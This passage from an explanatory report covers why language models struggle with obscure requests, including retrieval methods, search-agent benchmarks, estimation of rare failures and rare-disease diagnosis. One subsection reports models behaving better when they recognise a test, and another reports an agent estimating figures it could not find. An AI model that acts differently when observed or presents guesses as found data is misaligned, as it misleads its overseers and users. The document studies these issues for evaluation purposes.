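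Dense retrievers can have the opposite problem. In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) compared BM25 with DPR, a dense retriever, on two datasets. DPR had trained on the first, Natural Questions. The second was their own EntityQuestions, which includes simple questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" The table shows how often at least one of the top 20 passages contained the answer.

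| Questions | DPR | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80.1% | 64.4% |
| EntityQuestions, average | 49.7% | 72.0% |
| Where a person was born | 25.4% | 75.3% |
| Who a person's child is | 19.2% | 85.0% |

DPR did well on the most common subjects but quickly got worse as subjects became rarer, while BM25 was less sensitive to rarity. For the question "Who plays Thoros of Myr in Game of Thrones?", an example from *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), BM25 picked up the character's name and DPR didn't.

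An embedding compresses a whole passage into one list of numbers, which can lose unusual names. According to *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), a dense retriever often matches the type of answer a question needs, such as a place, but can't distinguish similar names. *What Are You Token About?* (2022) translated embeddings back into words. When DPR missed a passage that BM25 found, words shared by the question and the passage tended to rank lower in the translation.

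Further training can reduce the problem but make the retriever worse on other questions. Sciavolino and colleagues trained DPR further on up to 8,000 birthplace questions about other people, which raised its score on birthplaces from 25% to about 74% but lowered its score on Natural Questions from 80.1% to 62.8%. Retraining only the part that encodes passages worked almost as well on birthplaces as retraining everything, while retraining only the part that encodes questions reached 45.4%. DPR's encodings of passages about different people's births were apparently too similar to tell apart.

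A simpler solution is to combine dense and keyword search. In *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021), DPR, a dense retriever, found the answer to 56.6% of EntityQuestions in its top 20 passages, and BM25, a keyword retriever, found 70.8%. Together they found 73.3%. Newer dense retrievers may handle names better, but an exact-match search is still worth trying for an obscure name.

Word matching helps much less when the user has only a description. A search for "spreadsheet" might miss a library whose page uses only the phrase "parses XLSX files". Requests for rare options are usually descriptions, so they depend more on how well dense retrieval can find the right page by meaning.

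### Finding blind spots before anyone searches

Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, measured how often dense retrievers miss things that are related to a query. They took a random sample of Wikidata entries that also have an English Wikipedia page. For each one, such as a St. Martin's Church, they used the entries that Wikidata links to it as queries. One query might be the opening paragraph of the Wikipedia article on Romanesque architecture. The retriever then ranked the church's own opening paragraph in a pool of 800, in which none of the others had a direct link to the query. They scored each entry as follows:

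retrieval probability score = queries that rank the entry in the top 50 / all queries for that entry

A score of 0.2 means the retriever found the church for one query in five. Ranking the paragraphs at random would average about 0.06, because 50 is 6.25% of 800. Contriever averaged only about 0.11. ReasonIR, a newer retriever, found far more.

A score of 0.11 isn't an 89% failure rate for ordinary searches, because someone looking for a particular church would normally give more detail than its architectural style. The researchers showed that some entries are consistently harder to find than others, and that which ones can be partly predicted from the embeddings. Scores predicted from the embeddings alone had correlations of 0.64 to 0.78 with the measured scores, depending on the retriever. The researchers didn't sort the entries by popularity, so they haven't shown that the ones retrievers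 miss are mostly rare.

Their remedy, ARGUS, uses these predictions to improve a collection before anyone searches it. The software finds the names in each document and flags those with a predicted score below 0.3. It looks up each flagged name in a set of Wikipedia opening paragraphs using BM25, so this fix for dense retrieval relies on word matching. It then adds copies of the document to the collection, with either whole paragraphs attached or short explanations inserted by a language model. A page about an obscure church can then come up in a search for Romanesque architecture even if the original page never mentions the style.

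The researchers tested ARGUS with eight retrievers on three benchmarks. They scored the results out of 100, with higher scores when relevant documents were nearer the top. Attaching whole paragraphs raised the average score by 3.4 points on BRIGHT, 6.8 on ImpliRet and 1.7 on RAR-b. Inserting short explanations raised it by 2.4, 2.2 and 1.8 points respectively. The gains are useful, but many scores started below 20 and remained low.

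Explaining names at all seems to matter more than choosing which ones to explain. With the retriever BGE-M3, the ImpliRet score was 21.1 with nothing added and 21.7 with random Wikipedia paragraphs. Explaining every name raised it to 31.4 (33.5 in another of the paper's tables), and explaining only the names ARGUS flagged raised it to 36.2. ARGUS flagged 77% of the names in that benchmark and about 95% in the other two, so it was not very selective.

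For rare subjects, the biggest limitation is the reference text. Wikipedia paragraphs are no help with a software library or local official that has no article there. Taghavi and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on what the reference collection covers. An archive or a company could presumably use its own catalogue or glossary instead.

### Agents that keep searching

Finding something obscure often takes more than one search. A search agent is a model that searches, reads the results, decides what to look for next and repeats, sometimes for hundreds of steps.

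The best-known test of these agents is BrowseComp, which has 1,266 questions with short answers. *LakeQA* (2026) reports that BrowseComp's question writers started with a fact and added clues until no other answer fitted. They checked that up to five simple searches didn't reveal the answer, and made the question harder if another person could find the answer within ten minutes.

The best agents now answer more than 90% of these questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement from September 2026 lists the new model at 91.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 90.8%. Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% with several agents working together, according to R&D World (2026). Open-weight models vary more. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists Kimi K3 at 91.2% and Nemotron 3 Ultra at 44.4%.

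Writing each question backwards from its answer guarantees that the answer exists, is online and is easy to verify. An agent can check a candidate answer against each clue and stop when they all fit. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a similar test about Korea, explicitly requires questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify. A user who wants "a lesser-known novel I might like" gives no such clues, and a question about an invented package has no answer to find. A score above 90% is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent handles these requests.

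Some of the success on BrowseComp also comes from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) gave models the questions without any search tools, and the models answered between 20.4% and 44.5% of them correctly in at least one of four attempts. Leaks could account for some of this, since *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) warns that BrowseComp's questions and answers increasingly appear in papers and logs. A model with broad knowledge can also work out a likely answer from the clues.

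*LiveBrowseComp* tested agents on a fixed collection of documents with everything that supported the right answers removed. The agents answered an average of 6.2% of questions correctly, compared with 26.1% for the same models without search. The paper concludes that agents mostly search to confirm their own guesses and go astray when they find no confirmation. That is plausible, but the scores count only right answers. Some agents may have dropped a correct guess because they couldn't confirm it, as a careful researcher often would.

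The agents' search histories give more direct support. More than half of the queries were based on something that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a document. When a search returned evidence for the right answer, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

To see how agents do without help from memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions. Each depends on an obscure fact published in the previous 90 days, such as a minor software vulnerability or a small sports result. Without search, every model scored below 2%. People found the new questions about as hard as the old ones, solving 31% of them and 30% of the BrowseComp questions, but the agents did much worse:

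| Agent | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% |

Across all 11 agents, the drop ranged from 14 to 36 points. The best agents have improved since then, and the researchers left out the techniques that many commercial systems use to manage long searches, so current products would probably score higher on both tests. The gap between the tests is more informative than the scores because it shows that agents search best for things they have already partly learned, which is a disadvantage when someone wants a truly obscure answer.

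### Finding every item on a list

Most of these tests require one answer, but people who want rare options usually want a list. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) has 900 questions, many of which need a complete list. For one of them, the model must find every country with between 1 and 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%.

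An answer counted as fully correct only if it contained every right item and no wrong ones. The researchers also calculated an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and completeness. An answer with eight of ten right items and no wrong ones gets an F1 of 0.89 but isn't fully correct.

The best system in January 2026, Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent, had an average F1 score of 81.9% but answered only 66.1% of the questions fully correctly. Another 10.3% of its answers included every right item plus some wrong ones, and 10.0% had nothing right. In the other 14% or so, it found some of the right items but missed others. Gupta and colleagues say that agents tend to miss the obscure items, although they don't report results by rarity.

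Much of the difficulty is knowing when to stop, because an agent that has found eight items can't easily tell whether a ninth exists. If it stops too early, it will probably miss the hardest items to find, which are the ones a user looking for rare options wants most. But it may start adding items that don't belong if it searches for too long.

A request for lesser-known libraries is harder still, because nobody has a complete list to compare the answer with and the agent also has to judge how well known each library is. It could use download counts, which would be more reliable than the model's own impression.

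### Errors that remain after a search

An agent can find a real source and still make a claim the source doesn't support, as GPT-5.2 often did in *HALLUHARD*. Users who care about an obscure claim should open the source and look for the sentence that supports the claim.

Agents sometimes guess at information they couldn't find or read. Gupta and colleagues asked which of a group of European countries transported the least freight. The Gemini agent identified the right countries but couldn't find the figures, so it estimated them and ranked the countries incorrectly. GPT-5 Pro responded more honestly to a similar problem. It found a spreadsheet that seemed to contain the data it needed, reported that it couldn't open the file and stopped.

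Sometimes the answer is out of a search engine's reach, in an uncatalogued letter, a printed local history or a database that isn't indexed. A ranking system still returns its closest matches, because it only compares documents with one another. The model then gets several related pages that don't contain the answer. PopQA's figures suggest how harmful that can be, at least for an older model. A careful agent would say where it had looked and that it hadn't found the answer, without claiming that none exists.

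Web pages can also repeat something a model made up. Someone who searches for the title of a hallucinated reference may find papers that cite it, and an agent could easily take them as confirmation. The same could happen with an invented novel on a chatbot-written list of hidden gems. Ten pages that copied the same mistake prove no more than one, so the useful evidence is the item itself or a record from its publisher.

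### Training on restated documents

Searching doesn't change the model, so it has to look up the same obscure fact each time someone asks. If developers know in advance which documents matter, they can instead train the model on many restatements of each one, such as summaries, dialogues, and questions with answers.

Restating a document in several ways repeats its facts and can put them in both orders. For a software library, some versions would begin with the name and others with the description. Restating should therefore help with rare facts and with reverse questions.

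This could require a lot of extra text, because Kandpal and colleagues found that roughly doubling a model's accuracy took about a thousand times as many relevant documents. Restatements may be more efficient than web pages that merely mention the subject and the answer, since every restatement can include the fact itself. But they add no new information, and if the software that writes them makes a mistake, the model may be trained on it hundreds of times.

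This approach suits a fixed collection that many people ask about, such as a company's manuals or a court's rules. It is much less practical for obscure facts in general, because someone has to collect the documents first. Searching takes less work when one person needs a fact once. The two could also work well together. If agents search mostly from their own guesses, a model that has learned more about a specialist field should guess better what to search for.

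### Looking a name up in a catalogue

The easiest way to check a rare suggestion is to look up its name in an authoritative catalogue. The right catalogue is the registry that distributes the package (such as npm or PyPI) for software, a large library catalogue for a book, and the journal's own website for an article. The lookup takes seconds and doesn't depend on the model's memory or on what other websites repeat.

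Checking a model's suggestions against a catalogue can remove most of the invented ones. In the earlier beekeeping example, suppose that of every 100 lesser-known books a model suggests, 60 are real and 40 are invented. If the catalogue lists 95% of the real books, and 5% of the invented titles match some other real book, then 57 real suggestions and 2 invented ones pass the check. The invented share falls from 40% to about 3%, though the user wrongly rejects three real books. These numbers are illustrative, but the check should work well whenever the catalogue is fairly complete and invented names rarely match real ones.

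Comparing the other details catches many coincidental matches. If the title exists but the author and year are different, the model may have confused or combined two books. A missing record is strong evidence that a software package doesn't exist, because a package manager can't install a package from a registry that doesn't have it. It is weaker evidence that a letter in an archive doesn't exist, because the letter may be uncatalogued.

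A matching record proves only that something with that name exists. The book may be about a different subject, the article may contradict the claim it was cited for, and the software library may be too well known to count as an obscure answer. The user still has to read the description and, for a factual claim, the relevant passage. Software needs more caution because an attacker may have registered a package name that the model invented. The package's publisher, release history and source code are better guides than its existence to whether it is safe to install.

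## Testing how models behave on unusual requests

A company that offers a chatbot to millions of people needs to know in advance how often it will invent a package or recommend something unsuitable. Looking up a name in a catalogue only checks one answer after the model has given it. Tests on common requests are a weak guide to how often a model will fail on unusual ones, because it may behave differently on them. Safety training also tends to work less well on kinds of requests it didn't cover. A failure too rare to show up in testing can still happen often once many people use the model.

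### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a model fails on a share p of requests. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible:

95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 tests with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. Ten million requests could still produce about 30,000 failures, though the true number could be far lower, or even zero.

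If 100,000 tests produce no failures, the bound falls to 0.003%, or 300 failures in ten million requests. Lowering it to one expected failure would take about 30 million tests without a failure, three times the number of requests.

The bound also applies only to the mix of requests in the test. If only 10 of the 1,000 test requests are for rare options, the bound for those requests is 26%, not 0.3%. A model that failed on a quarter of such requests would still have about a 6% chance of passing all ten.

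Asking each question only once also hides failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small models on 313 harmful requests that they should refuse. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters complied with 1.6% of the requests when its software always chose the most probable token. It complied at least once with 74% of them when it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling. For Olmo 3, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These requests were harmful, not obscure, but the same problem affects any test that collects one answer per prompt.

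### Forecasting from the worst prompts

A test can reveal more if it measures how close each prompt comes to causing a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. A few prompts with high probabilities often account for much of the risk, so the researchers forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

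They convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests a straight-line relation among the highest scores:

ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line. To forecast the worst of n prompts, they set the share to 1/n and solve for ψ.

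Suppose, for example, that the worst prompt in 100 fails with probability 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10^−4. The tenfold increase in prompts cuts the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4, and the straight line means that each further tenfold increase cuts it by another third. The exponent is then 2.67 for the worst prompt in 10,000, a failure rate of about 0.2%, and 1.78 for the worst in 100,000, a failure rate of about 1.7%, or one in 60 answers. The test of 1,000 prompts used to make this prediction might well contain no failures.

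Jones and colleagues tried this on older Claude models, with prompts seeking instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

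The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which can be tiny. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key piece of information, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5.

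The method forecasts the effect of more requests but assumes they come from the same source as the test prompts, which is its main limitation for unusual requests. Results from a thousand requests for popular libraries therefore can't be used to forecast what happens when people ask for obscure ones. The researchers also checked forecasts only up to about a thousandfold increase in scale, and a fit to ten points depends heavily on which prompts happened to be in the test.

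### Estimating very small probabilities

Low-probability estimation is meant to measure how likely a rare output is without waiting for it to appear in ordinary sampling. To test estimation methods against known answers, Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran three tiny models, with one, two and four layers, on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each of eight kinds. They then picked output tokens that appeared between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

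One approach, importance sampling, looks for inputs that are likely to produce the rare output. This makes the output far too common in the sample, so the method corrects for it with weights. If ordinary sampling draws input x with probability p(x) and the new sampling draws it with probability q(x), then:

estimated probability = average of [p(x)/q(x) if x produces the output, otherwise 0]

An input that the new method draws 1,000 times too often therefore counts for one-thousandth as much.

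The other approach, activation extrapolation, can estimate how likely a rare output is without finding an input that produces it. The most successful version records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and splits each record into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the rare output. This works well only if the two parts are close to independent.

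Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. However, Wu and Hilton had used the true probabilities to adjust each method's estimates before scoring them. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that real testers don't have those probabilities. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave estimates of exactly zero for the rarest outputs because it found no input that produced them. The recombination method's estimates tended to be too high.

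Parulekar and Liu's own method treats one very rare event as a chain of less rare ones, just as a one-in-a-million event can be split into six successive one-in-ten events. Its estimates were less biased but varied more. The best method depends on how much harm each kind of error would do, since an overestimate wastes effort, while an estimate of zero for an event that can happen can leave a potential catastrophe unnoticed.

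All these results come from the same tiny models, with inputs made of independently chosen tokens and outputs one token long, so they don't show how often a chatbot will invent a book when someone asks for an obscure one.

Newer methods work on whole answers from ordinary chatbots. Angell and colleagues steer a model toward the unwanted behavior, sample its answers and weight them to correct for the steering. This matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They also used it to estimate hallucination rates on 20 leading questions. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that pauses the model partway through many answers, copies the unfinished ones that look most likely to end in failure and drops some of the others. The copies split the original's weight, so the final estimate is correct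 on average.

Both methods need access to the model's internal activity, which outside testers of commercial chatbots usually lack. They are also unnecessary for most errors about rare options. The fabrication rates in earlier sections were often several percent or more, and testers can measure rates that high with a few hundred answers. The methods are better suited to rare but serious failures, such as recommending a package that contains malicious code.

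### A test plan for rare options

Existing tests such as *AA-Omniscience* use questions about particular obscure facts rather than requests for lists of little-known things. A test of such requests could build on the earlier proposal to compare a plain prompt with one that asks for something obscure.

The basic unit would be a set of matched prompts that differ only in the rarity they ask for:

- "Name five Scala libraries for reading spreadsheets"
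- "Name five less common Scala libraries for reading spreadsheets"
- "Name five little-known Scala libraries for reading spreadsheets"
- "Name five Scala libraries for reading spreadsheets that almost nobody uses"

Testing several grades of obscurity can show whether errors rise steadily or jump at a certain point. Testers should define each grade beforehand, for example by download counts, to check whether the model's answers become rarer as the requests do. They should also list the real packages in each grade. If only three little-known libraries exist, a request for five tests whether the model will stop at three. As in the earlier proposal, testers should compare the error rate with that of the less famous answers to the plain prompt.

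Each grade needs several wordings, because a difference between two single prompts could come from their wording rather than from rarity. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests in 25 ways without changing their meaning, and the estimated chance of a harmful answer often shifted by orders of magnitude. For one request to Qwen2.5, the estimated chance was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the worst rewording. That example exaggerates the typical effect because it is the most extreme of 25.

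Some requests should be decoys with no correct answer. They might name an invented package, as in *Refusing the Impossible*, or ask for libraries in an empty category. The invented names should resemble real ones, and each decoy should be paired with a request about something real but obscure, so that a model can't do well by rejecting everything unfamiliar. Testers should keep the decoys private, because once the names appear online, later models may learn them and attackers may register packages under them.

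A single accuracy score would hide the differences that matter most to users. The table shows how two hypothetical models might fill 100 lists, each naming five little-known libraries.

| Outcome for each of 500 places | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success: real, suitable and little known | 260 | 200 |
| Falsely "rare": real and suitable but well known | 40 | 180 |
| Error: real but unsuitable | 60 | 30 |
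| Fabrication: does not exist | 140 | 10 |
| Abstention: place left empty | 0 | 80 |

Model B named 420 packages, of which 410 exist, but fewer than half of the 420 were what the user wanted. A test that checked only whether packages exist would therefore overrate it. Model A found more little-known libraries but made up 14 times as many names as Model B did, so the better choice again depends on whether the user checks every name.

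Testers should repeat each request, but more prompts are usually worth more than more repeats, because answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. With m answers per prompt and a correlation ρ between them, the answers carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

total answers / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between answers to the same prompt (ρ) is 0.2, 100 prompts with 50 answers each give about as much information as 460 independent answers. Using 500 prompts with 10 answers each produces the same total number of answers but gives as much information as nearly 1,800 independent ones. Repeating prompts is still useful for finding those on which the model fails only occasionally.

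Software can check whether a package exists by looking it up in a catalogue, but judging whether it suits the request may take an expert. The lookup should come first, because an expert or a language model acting as judge might mistake a real but obscure package for a fabrication. Two experts should rate the same sample of answers without knowing which prompt or model produced them, and the testers should report how often the experts disagreed.

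### Consistency on easy questions

A new test from Google also uses repeated sampling, but its questions are easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 prompts in groups of four related questions. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The test measures whether a model answers correctly every time, across repeated attempts and related questions.

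The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. When the test required consistent success across each group, their scores averaged 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so most failures did not come from missing knowledge.

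These scores probably overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also chose questions on which a failure would seem absurd. Selecting questions this way is sensible for finding weaknesses, but the questions aren't a random sample of what people ask.

Testers could apply the same strict standard to rare options by requiring every item in every list to be real. They shouldn't require the same answer each time, because someone who wants unusual suggestions benefits from variety. If each item has an independent 10% chance of being invented, a five-item list has a 59% chance of containing only real items, and four such lists in a row have a 12% chance. A high score on *Humanity's First Exam* doesn't predict how a model will do on this measure, because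 a model that reads a neon sign perfectly may know nothing about obscure libraries.

### Whether odd prompts look like tests

Strange requests and invented names may lead a model to recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this could distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it infers that a simulation has no real consequences.

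Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they think they are being tested. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment from the system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model) for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing internal components linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention being tested much less often, but also increased its misaligned behavior. This suggests that the ordinary test results were too favorable, though changing a model's internal activity can also affect its behavior in other ways. OpenAI also reports that awareness of being tested has influenced alignment test results.

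These findings concern misconduct, not factual errors. Awareness of being tested can't help a model recall a library it never learned, but it could make the model more careful about what it claims. The model would then abstain more often and fabricate less in tests than in ordinary use.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which describes work at the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes two reasons a model may recognize that it is being tested: the task itself and the test environment. The first may be unavoidable for high-stakes tasks that nobody currently gives to models. Requests for little-known books and software libraries don't have this problem because people often make them. A question about a package that doesn't exist can also be realistic, since the user may have got the name from another chatbot. A series of quiz questions with no context looks more like a test.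 Testers could put the same request in a quiz and in an ordinary conversation, then compare the error rates.

Taking the prompts from real use answers the objection more thoroughly. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers took conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. The rate at which the new model showed signs of suspecting a test was much closer to the rate in real traffic than the rate in traditional tests was.

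They then checked the predictions against what happened after release. For disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least half, the replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. But across all 20 categories of misbehavior, the predicted rates for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The worst prediction was for using web search as a calculator, which was 21 times as common as predicted.

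Outside researchers can't see private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that 95% of predictions based on it were within about a factor of 11 of the real rates. The predictions were much worse for six categories that the researchers associate with agents and tools, including fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty, which are two of the most relevant to rare answers.

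Even recent conversations contain few unusual requests. If 1 in 500 users asks for something little known, a random sample of 100,000 conversations will include about 200 such requests. If the model fails on none of them, the upper bound on its failure rate for such requests would still be 1.5%. Testers would do better to search the logs for these requests and include many more of them. They could also create matched prompts in a realistic setting by changing only the words in each request that ask for something rare.

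Testers should then report the failure rate for unusual requests separately, because a low overall rate can hide frequent failures on them. If 0.2% of requests are for rare options, and the model fails on 10% of those and on nothing else, its overall failure rate is only 0.02%. In ten million requests, that is 2,000 failures, all affecting people who asked for something unusual.

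## Fields where the rare answer is the right one

In some work, people need a rare answer because the common ones are wrong. A doctor may have ruled out every ordinary explanation for a patient's symptoms, and a lawyer may need a ruling on an unusual point from one particular court. A programmer may use equipment that few packages support, and a historian may be looking for a single letter. Language models can help with all of these, but whether people should use them depends heavily on how easily someone can check a suggestion and what happens if nobody does.

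### Rare diseases and hard cases

A rare disease is one that affects fewer than one person in 2,000, according to the review *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*. Researchers have described more than 7,000 rare diseases, which together affect over 300 million people. Patients wait an average of four to eight years for a diagnosis.

A typical diagnostic request gives a patient's symptoms and test results and asks what could explain them. This probably reverses the order the model saw in training, because medical texts often name a disease first and then describe its symptoms.

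Doctors already had specialized programs for diagnosing rare diseases, such as Exomiser, which work from a patient's symptoms and other observable traits. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025) compared language models with traditional tools in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* and found that the models did worse. They first released that work in 2024, so the models they tested are now old.

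Newer systems combine a language model with search and medical databases. One of them, DeepRare, extracts symptoms from a patient's records, ranks genetic variants and consults guidelines. It then produces a ranked list of possible diseases with links to the evidence. The review *AI agents in clinical practice* reports an accuracy of 70.6% for DeepRare and, on 50 complex cases, 95.2% agreement among experts that its output was valid and traceable. Traceable reasoning is useful to a doctor, but the diagnosis can be wrong even when the cited papers are real.

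Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) correctly diagnosed 83% of complex cases in a study published in *Science* in October 2026, compared with 36% for general physicians who could consult reference materials, according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026).

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test, built from 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The system or physician being tested starts with a few sentences about the patient, asks questions, orders tests and then commits to one diagnosis. A separate model holds the case file and reveals only the information requested. If the original doctors never ran a requested test, that model makes up a plausible result. Another model grades the diagnosis, counting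 it as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the true diagnosis.

MAI-DxO has one language model play all five members of a medical panel. For example, one member keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another looks for evidence against the leading one. The panel improved accuracy only slightly when the underlying model was already good. OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% alone, 81.9% with the panel, and 85.5% with several panels working in parallel. A single panel reduced cost more, from $7,850 to $4,735 per case.

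Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) calls the cases "highly unusual and confusing", but the diseases weren't necessarily rare. In the 2025 version, the diagnoses ranged from Covid-19 pneumonia to a newborn's low blood sugar caused by a tumor. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered expensive brain tests and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitizer and got it right, at less than a quarter of the cost. The case was hard because the diagnosis depended on thinking to ask that question, not on knowing about an obscure disease.

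The main results in the 2025 paper don't separate rare diseases from common ones, so an overall score such as 83% isn't an accuracy rate for rare diseases. On more typical emergency cases, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports 80% for the system and 47% for physicians. The system did about equally well on both sets, while physicians did worse on the harder cases in the 2025 paper.

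The comparison probably makes doctors look worse than they are in practice. Nori and colleagues recruited only generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. The physicians scored 20% in the 2025 version, when they couldn't look anything up, and 36% later, so access to references may explain much of the rise.

Models also seem weaker at producing a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Doctors usually start with this list, and it matters a great deal for rare diseases because they are unlikely to test for a disease that isn't on it. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that Arya Rao and colleagues found models good at naming the final diagnosis but worse at producing the list. The researchers had disabled web search and reasoning, according to Fierce Healthcare's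 *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. Their results may therefore understate what current products can do, especially since reasoning gave the largest gains on rare facts in the Wikipedia test by Calderon and colleagues.

### How many false alarms come with each case caught

Nori and colleagues' test included no patients who were healthy or had a harmless complaint, so it couldn't measure how often the system diagnoses a disease the patient doesn't have. For rare diseases, that rate can matter more than the share of real cases the system catches.

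Suppose a hospital network screens a million people for a disease that affects 1 in 2,000, using a system that flags 90% of the people who have the disease and 1% of those who don't. The system catches 450 of the 500 people with the disease, but it also flags 9,995 of the 999,500 people without it. Someone it flags therefore has only a 4.3% chance of having the disease.

If p is the share of people tested who have the disease, s the share of real cases the system flags and f the share of other people it flags, then:

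false alarms per case caught = f(1 − p)/(s × p)

The table uses the same system, with s at 90% and f at 1%, in groups where the disease is more or less common.

| Share of people tested who have the disease | False alarms per case caught | Chance that a flagged person has it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,111 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22 | 4.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.1 | 48% |
| 1 in 20 | 0.2 | 83% |

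The same system could be close to useless for screening the public but valuable in a specialist clinic, because other doctors have already selected the clinic's patients. If 1 in 2,000 people have the disease, the system would have to flag no more than 0.045% of people without it to keep false alarms to one per case.

A second test can remove most of the false alarms. If a laboratory test confirms 95% of the 450 real cases and wrongly confirms 1% of the 9,995 false ones, about 428 real cases and 100 false ones remain. A confirmed patient then has an 81% chance of having the disease, up from 4.3% before the second test. This works only if the two tests make mostly unrelated mistakes. A blood or genetic test probably meets that condition much better than a second language model that learned from similar text.

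These numbers matter for systems such as RESCUE, which Liu, Geltzeiler and colleagues (2026) designed to search all of a hospital's electronic records for possible rare diseases. Looking for any rare disease is easier than looking for a particular one. The 300 million people affected are nearly 4% of the world's population, so the example system would raise only about 0.3 false alarms per case if it only had to decide whether a patient had any rare disease. The real number would be higher because many of these people already have a diagnosis, which leaves fewer new cases to find.

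False alarms become a problem again when a system has to name the specific disease. If it checked a healthy person separately for each of 7,000 diseases, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check, it would raise seven false alarms on average.

### Court cases that do not exist

Lawyers often need an obscure precedent, such as a ruling by one state's appeals court on an unusual kind of lease. Only a handful of suitable rulings may exist, and perhaps none closely matches the client's situation. A language model can invent a ruling that matches perfectly, because it can make up facts and an outcome to suit the request. A precedent that matches unusually well therefore deserves an especially careful check.

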